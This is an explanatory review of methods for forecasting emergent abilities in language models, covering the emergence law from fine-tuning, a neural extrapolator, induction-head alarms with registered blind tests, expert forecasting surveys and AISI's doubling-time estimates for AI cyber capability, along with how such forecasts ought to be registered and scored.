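Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which larger open models had already risen above floor performance, because they needed known jumps to check the forecasts against. The experiment therefore couldn't produce a false alarm, and it doesn't show how the method behaves on a task without a jump. The emergence law always gives some value of $E$, which would amount to a forecast of "never" only if it were below any loss the model family could reach.

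The researchers compared several formulas for $E(D)$ against the known answers on these tasks and kept the best one, so its accuracy there partly reflects hindsight. They also tested it on a second OpenLLaMA series with different training text. It correctly predicted that this series would rise above the floor on MMLU at a higher loss on a shared text than the first series, and its predicted threshold was off by only 0.007.

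"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" makes one forecast whose outcome was unknown. It concerns APPS, a difficult set of programming problems on which the three LLaMA 2 models tested scored at most 0.16 percent. The emergence law predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Another method of estimating the uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion. Testing the forecast would require a larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same text. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, falls inside both ranges but can't serve as a test, because Meta trained it on different and much more text.

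Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an existing ability. On MMLU, changing only the prompt had almost no effect, while fine-tuning that adjusts very few parameters worked about as well as full fine-tuning. The explanation matters for tasks that combine many skills, where they suspect fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may help less.

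### A network that learns from other training runs

All these methods assume a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a team at New York University trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to extrapolate without one. The training data came from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run gave one accuracy history for each of 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 histories. To forecast a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies so far and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It returns a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point.

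The team gave NeuNeu the first 20 percent of each new run and scored its predictions for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from average loss. The logistic curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but unlike NeuNeu, they didn't use the new run's early accuracies. Those accuracies were very useful, since a version of the network without loss information kept about 90 percent of NeuNeu's advantage over the curves.

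All the training runs already existed, so this test is retrospective. The split was still fair because the network had not seen the test runs. These included new random seeds, new training text, models of up to 12 billion parameters and one model with a partly different architecture. When the team withheld 13 of the tasks from training, the network predicted results on those about as well as on the others. But the forecast covers at most a fivefold increase in compute within a run that has already begun, so a developer can't use it before training starts.

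Does a low average error show skill at jumps? It needn't. Suppose a forecaster predicts no change on any of 66 tasks. On 65 of them accuracy drifts a little, and the forecast misses by 1 point on average. On the last task, accuracy leaps from 25 to 75 percent halfway through the forecast period, so the average miss over that period is 25 points. The overall error is

$$\frac{65\times1+25}{66}\approx1.4$$

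points. This forecaster missed the only jump completely and still had a lower average error than NeuNeu's.

Many of the real tasks also leave little room for large errors. Always predicting a task's average accuracy in the earlier runs would miss by only 3.9 points on MMLU and 2.4 on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning. NeuNeu cuts those errors to 2.0 and 0.8, a clear improvement, but a method could achieve it by recognizing early whether a run is above or below average. The paper breaks down the errors by task and by type of run, but not by whether accuracy jumped, so its results don't settle the question. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, and the team notes that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

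The comparison is also a later test of logistic curves, which Meta's developers used for their second step. Even with the true loss supplied, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on the unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar ones. This suggests that a logistic curve fitted to one family may work badly on another. The result doesn't transfer directly to Llama 3, because its developers used the likelihood of correct answers instead of the average loss on general text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* counts OpenAI's and Meta's methods among the many attempts to predict task scores, and concludes that reliable prediction is still an open problem.

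*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Which predictions were forecasts

A registered forecast is a prediction recorded, with all its choices fixed, before the result existed. A retrospective test applies a method to existing results that weren't used to fit it. Only two of the predictions are registered forecasts, and neither has successfully predicted where a jump occurs. The GPT-4 forecast concerned problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve, and the APPS forecast has no result. Hu's team say they made their prediction in advance but don't show a record, so it falls between the two kinds.

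| Prediction | Kind | Increase in compute | Result | Chosen as a known jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | Registered forecast, by OpenAI's account | At least 1,000 times | Close on most groups of problems, no error figures | No |
| Snell and colleagues, LLaMA 2 on APPS | Registered forecast, through publication | About 4.6 times | Unknown | No, the jump had not happened |
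| Hu and colleagues, 2.4-billion model | Made before training, by the team's account, with no record shown | 2.5 times | Missed by 0.05 to 19 percent of the pass rate | Emoji Movie was a known case |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC Challenge | Retrospective test, since no registration is mentioned | 3,800 times for likelihood, about 45 for accuracy | Slightly too low, no error figure | No |
| Snell and colleagues, four benchmarks | Retrospective test | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 of the loss threshold | Yes, all four |
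| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 66 tasks | Retrospective test | Up to 5 times, within a run | Missed by 1.99 points on average | No |

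## What a forecast must fix in advance, and how it is scored

If a published forecast seems to have located a jump, readers will have to compare the result with what the forecaster wrote. Loose wording would let almost any result count as a success.

### What to write down

A forecast must record eight things before the result exists. The middle column shows what someone could have written in 2020, before OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 model.

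| What to fix | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task and way of prompting | 2,000 three-digit sums, exact match, solved examples in the prompt | Switching to an easier task or a better prompt after a miss |
| Absolute pass mark | 50 percent correct | Moving the mark to wherever the jump came |
| Scale axis and model family | Parameters, GPT-3 family | Claiming success from another family, or on another axis |
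| Frozen rule | The formula, and the smaller models used to fit it | Keeping whichever fit came closest |
| Interval or probability | An 80 percent chance that the 175-billion model passes | Calling any near miss a success |
| Lead | Issued when the largest trained model has 13 billion parameters | Passing off a jump already under way as a prediction |
| Cases where the ability never appears | The same forecast for five-digit sums | Predicting success everywhere and ignoring the false alarms |
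| Simple baseline | "The next model will score the same as the last" | Taking credit for what anyone could have predicted |

Changing the prompt can produce a jump in performance without any change in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster who doesn't fix the prompt in advance can keep looking for one that makes the prediction appear correct.

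Five-digit sums are a useful test because the largest GPT-3 gets only about 9 percent of them right. If a rule had predicted a pass on both three-digit and five-digit sums, it would have been right about the three-digit sums, but the five-digit prediction would have been a false alarm.

One result can't prove a probability wrong. Abilities given a 70 percent chance of appearing should fail to appear three times in ten. The Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened, works for forecasts as well as for multiple-choice answers, and lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the ability appears and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. If the true chance is 70 percent, the 70 percent forecast averages 0.21, only slightly better. It takes around 90 outcomes to distinguish, by two standard errors, events that happen 70 percent of the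 time from events that happen 60 percent of the time, and there are far fewer forecasts of emergence than that.

Forecast intervals need to be scored on both how often they contain the result and how wide they are, because an interval that covers every possible model size will always contain the result.

### Predicting when a model starts to copy

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* meets most of these requirements for one ability, induction, which means recognizing repeated text and copying what came next the first time. If "red" was followed by "kite" earlier in a text, a model capable of induction predicts "kite" after the next "red". Small transformers, which share the basic design of most language models, do this with two attention heads in successive layers. The previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second head uses those records to find the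 word that came after the earlier "red". Since the second head depends on the first, an observer who sees the first appear can expect the ability to follow.

Gunner Levi Howe, the paper's only author, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random seeds. The training text was in an artificial language in which each token makes some next tokens likelier than others, and in which passages repeat after gaps of varying length. (With a fixed gap, the models could have copied by counting back the same distance every time. Howe's first design had this flaw, and a trial run exposed it.)

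Howe counted induction as present once a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats in two tests in a row. A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms, so an advantage of 2 nats means the model typically gives the right token about seven times the probability. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm came before induction in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the run. Runs with earlier alarms nearly always developed induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

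For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on the training loss, set at the level that worked best in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but it was detecting the jump as it happened. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the ability had appeared. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison, so by that standard the internal signal did not beat the loss alarm. Howe reports this and argues that forecasters should always give the correlation and the lead together.

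A third, even simpler baseline uses only the timing of earlier runs. All 30 runs acquired induction within 875 steps of step 6,525, so someone who knew this could have forecast that interval before the next run with the same settings began. The alarm narrows the interval from 1,750 steps to 300, but only after most of the wait is over.

Howe measured how far the 975-step rule missed on half of the runs, then set the 300-step interval to allow for misses of about that size on the other half. All 15 runs in that other half fell inside the interval. This test wasn't blind, so Howe fixed and recorded the whole rule before training any more models. The rule was that induction would occur between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm.

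The first blind test used a wider network and less repetitive text. Induction appeared inside the interval in 10 of 10 runs, and the registered standard was 7. The second test used a newly generated language, and induction appeared inside the interval in 9 of 10 runs. Each test also included three runs in which induction couldn't form, and none of them set off the alarm.

This is a good result for a frozen rule, though 20 runs are too few to measure its reliability precisely. A rule whose intervals were right only 78 percent of the time would do at least this well in about 5 percent of such tests. The second test's language had a new table of which tokens tend to follow which, but it was the same kind of language, so the abstract's phrase "entirely different" is an exaggeration.

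### An alarm that went off every time

Howe's first set of runs included 15 that could never acquire induction, and the alarm did not go off in any of them. Ten trained on text without any repetition, and five had only one layer, so they could not have two heads in sequence.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway in the ten runs without repetition. It didn't, because in that language the current token is enough to predict the next one, and looking one token further back helps only when text repeats. The simple alarm's clean record therefore depended on this property of the language. So Howe designed a language in which the token before the current one also affects what comes next. A model trained on it benefits from a previous-token head whether or not it ever learns induction. Howe registered the prediction that the simple alarm would fail on this language, and it went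 off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A signal can come before an ability every time the ability appears and still be useless as a warning. The model may need the same component for something else, so the signal can also appear without the ability. Studying only the runs in which the ability appeared would not have revealed this.

The fix was to also require a small, measurable amount of copying in the model's output at the same test. Howe had fixed this combined rule beforehand. It raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs where induction did appear, it ranked the timing perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Copying alone wasn't enough either, since it briefly raised false alarms in two runs. In the original language, early copying had been almost uncorrelated with timing (rank correlation −0.03), so it seems to work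 only as a check on the internal signal.

The properly combined alarm never went off in any of the 33 blocked runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9 percent. Such rates matter a great deal if most of the abilities a developer watches for never appear. Suppose a developer watches for 100 abilities and two will appear. Even at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the limit Howe set for choosing alarms, there would be about five false alarms and at most two real ones.

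Some blocked cases are runs that lack an ability only because training stopped too early, and an alarm on one of those may be correct. Howe treats them separately from runs that learned the wrong thing and from runs designed to fail. Howe also requires at least five cases without the ability in both the tuning set and the test set. He adopted this minimum after tuning one rule against a single case and getting a meaningless fit.

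Before the language experiments, Howe studied 466 runs of small networks that memorize their training examples first and only much later get new ones right, a delay known as grokking. One signal seemed to predict this ability 34,200 steps before it appeared. When Howe tested the signal unchanged on new runs, it raised false alarms. It had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had interfered with, and interference happened to correlate with when the ability appeared.

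### A pass mark that moved and a ratio that held

For the Pythia models, Howe first set the pass mark at half of each run's highest score. An outlier late in one model's training then raised the maximum, and the pass mark with it, which ruined the definition. The same kind of rule had already failed in the grokking experiments. It also couldn't have worked for live forecasting, since nobody knows a run's highest score until the run is over. Howe replaced it with fixed pass marks everywhere, such as 2 nats for induction.

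GPT-3's addition scores show the same problem across model sizes. The best score among the seven smaller models is 8.4 percent, so a threshold set at half the maximum is 4.2 percent, which the family crosses between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Including the largest model, which scores 80.4 percent, raises the threshold to 40.2 percent and moves the crossing to between 13 and 175 billion parameters, even though the smaller models' scores haven't changed.

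Howe's other choice made in hindsight, a fixed lead of 975 steps between alarm and ability, did better and passed two blind tests. Howe wanted to know why. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. In either case, a gap of 975 steps would grow to over 2,200, far beyond the frozen interval. The rule had passed because the first two tests happened not to change the pace of training much.

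Looking back over 80 runs, Howe then noticed that the alarm had come at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the ability. The median was 84.3 percent and the range was 73.9 to 89.8 percent. Turned round, this gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}},$$

where both times count from the start of training. An alarm at step 5,000 puts the ability at about step 5,950. The paper labels this as a pattern found after the fact. Howe then registered an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and trained five new models at a learning rate that none of the 80 had used. All five fell inside, and there were no false alarms.

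The interval was wide, however. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is more than four times the width of the earlier interval. A rule that was right only 55 percent of the time would also succeed in all five runs one time in 20. The ratios are better evidence, because they ranged from 1.160 to 1.226, so the single figure of 1.19 was within 3 percent of the true value in every run. Unlike the 80 earlier runs, these five were not used to derive the ratio. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84 percent, or whether it would be the same for other abilities and designs.

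### How far induction is from the abilities people worry about

Howe appears to have worked alone, outside any institution, on a single consumer graphics card. The registrations are dated entries in Howe's own public code repository. This is much better than no record, but an independent registry would give stronger assurance that the dates are right and nothing is missing. The paper lists eleven failures of its own rules and predictions, which makes selective reporting less likely. The most important next step is for someone else to repeat the work.

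The models that Howe trained have at most two layers, and induction is one of the few abilities whose internal parts researchers understand well. There is some evidence from larger public models, where the previous-token head formed before induction in seven series from three families. OLMo-2, an open model, had the head but showed no copying after 1 billion tokens of training, and it could copy by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. But all five Pythia series acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can show that the head comes first but not whether its timing predicts differences between runs.

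These forecasts also concern timing within a training run. They can't predict whether a model ten times larger will have an ability that today's models lack, which is what methods based on smaller models are meant to do. The warning comes late, too. If an ability were due on day 90 of a run and the same fraction held, the warning would come around day 76, leaving two weeks to respond.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* acknowledges that obstacles remain. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and a developer of the largest models usually has only one run to look at, with no comparison runs in which the ability can't form. Howe suggests creating comparison runs by removing the training text that an ability needs or by changing the model's design, and thinks a library of such runs would be the most useful thing to carry over. Building the library with full-size models would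 be expensive, but developers could start with smaller ones, where false alarms cost little to discover.

### Public forecasts with the marks set beforehand

Surveys of forecasters satisfy some of the same requirements at much lower cost, because the organizers fix the benchmark and the date before anyone answers. But the surveys track progress by calendar time, which combines the effects of growth in compute, better data and new training methods. Organizers also usually ask how high a score will be by a certain date, not at what scale an ability will appear.

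The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the institute's survey from November and December 2025, which asked for the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, more than four years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

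The experts were clearly too cautious, but it is hard to say by how much. The benchmark's problems change over time. GPT-5.2 got its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. The outcome still can't fall below 33 percent, so one easy set would be enough to raise it permanently. According to a reader's comment under the Institute's post, there are 15 hard problems. If that is right, 33 percent is five problems and 14 percent is about two. A model able to solve 14 percent of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain one model's score, but it could more plausibly explain the best score among many models.

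A fixed set of problems would have made the forecast easier to score, but the answers to old problems can end up in a model's training data.

Forecasters have done better on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were fairly close on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges and the only one of the five benchmarks that measures a dangerous skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch's analyst read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and guessed that some had judged by how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending its existing trend. If so, a simple trend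 baseline might have been more accurate than their forecasts.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as having one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked how high METR's measure of task length, at a required success rate of 80 percent, would get by the end of 2026. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the general public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

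Anyone could have made a rough forecast by extending a trend from 1.5 hours:

| Assumed doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Task length at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | The past six years, as Bengio and colleagues give it | 3.4 hours |
| 4.2 months | Results since late 2024 | 6 hours |

The experts' median matches the slower trend, though they may not have calculated it that way. Both rates came from real data, so a forecaster who already knew the outcome could easily pick the one that fit better and call it the obvious baseline. The late Mythos result also makes the forecasts' lead time unclear, because anyone who answered in the last few days might already have seen it. The final outcome will be the longest task length reached by the end of the year, so it can only equal or exceed the early result.

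### Refitting a trend after a surprise

The 4.2-month rate is an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, published in May 2026, applies the same kind of measure to hacking. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its test suite, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

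The effect on any forecast would have been large. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks from there takes almost five doublings, or about 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second.

AISI checked whether a single model was responsible for the February figure by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put eight-hour tasks 20 to 25 months away. That range shows how much the fitted curve depends on each of the older models. Anyone who used it as a forecast interval would have been far too confident, because it doesn't account for later models departing from the curve, as the next two did.

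Refitting after a surprise is sensible, since keeping the 8-month rate would have meant ignoring evidence. The new curve fits the results so far better than the old one, and it is probably a better starting point for the next forecast. But the results that led to the refit can't also count as successful predictions. The February curve was first tested when the next models arrived, and it predicted slower progress than they showed. A third curve fitted to include those models would also describe the results well, but it would not yet have predicted any.

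Both estimates were too slow, which might mean that progress is speeding up and doesn't follow a constant doubling time. It might also reflect one unusual pair of models, and AISI says it can't yet tell which. Its test suite makes the question harder to answer, because the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results show that the old trend was too low but not by how much, which makes it hard for a forecaster to compare a constant doubling time with a shrinking one.

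AISI's two estimates weren't registered forecasts. AISI made the February estimate internally and published it after the newer results had come in. It also says that its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any given threshold. A forecast based on the curve would have to name a future model or a date, the test suite, the limit on how much text a model may process per task, and an interval for the result. It should also name the exact model version, because a prediction about "Mythos Preview" could have been wrong for one version and right for the next. A later version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

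### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably predict when specific abilities will emerge. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and don't yet know whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast. This makes planning difficult for governments, which can't easily anticipate when a system will suddenly acquire a strategically important ability.

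Howe's paper appeared five months later, so the judgement doesn't take it into account. The paper is a counterexample to the claim that emergence can never be forecast, but Bengio and colleagues don't make that claim. They are concerned with large general models whose next important abilities have no known precursor. A stronger reason to revise the judgement would be a series of registered forecasts from several developers, covering abilities that their current models lack, including some abilities that never appear.
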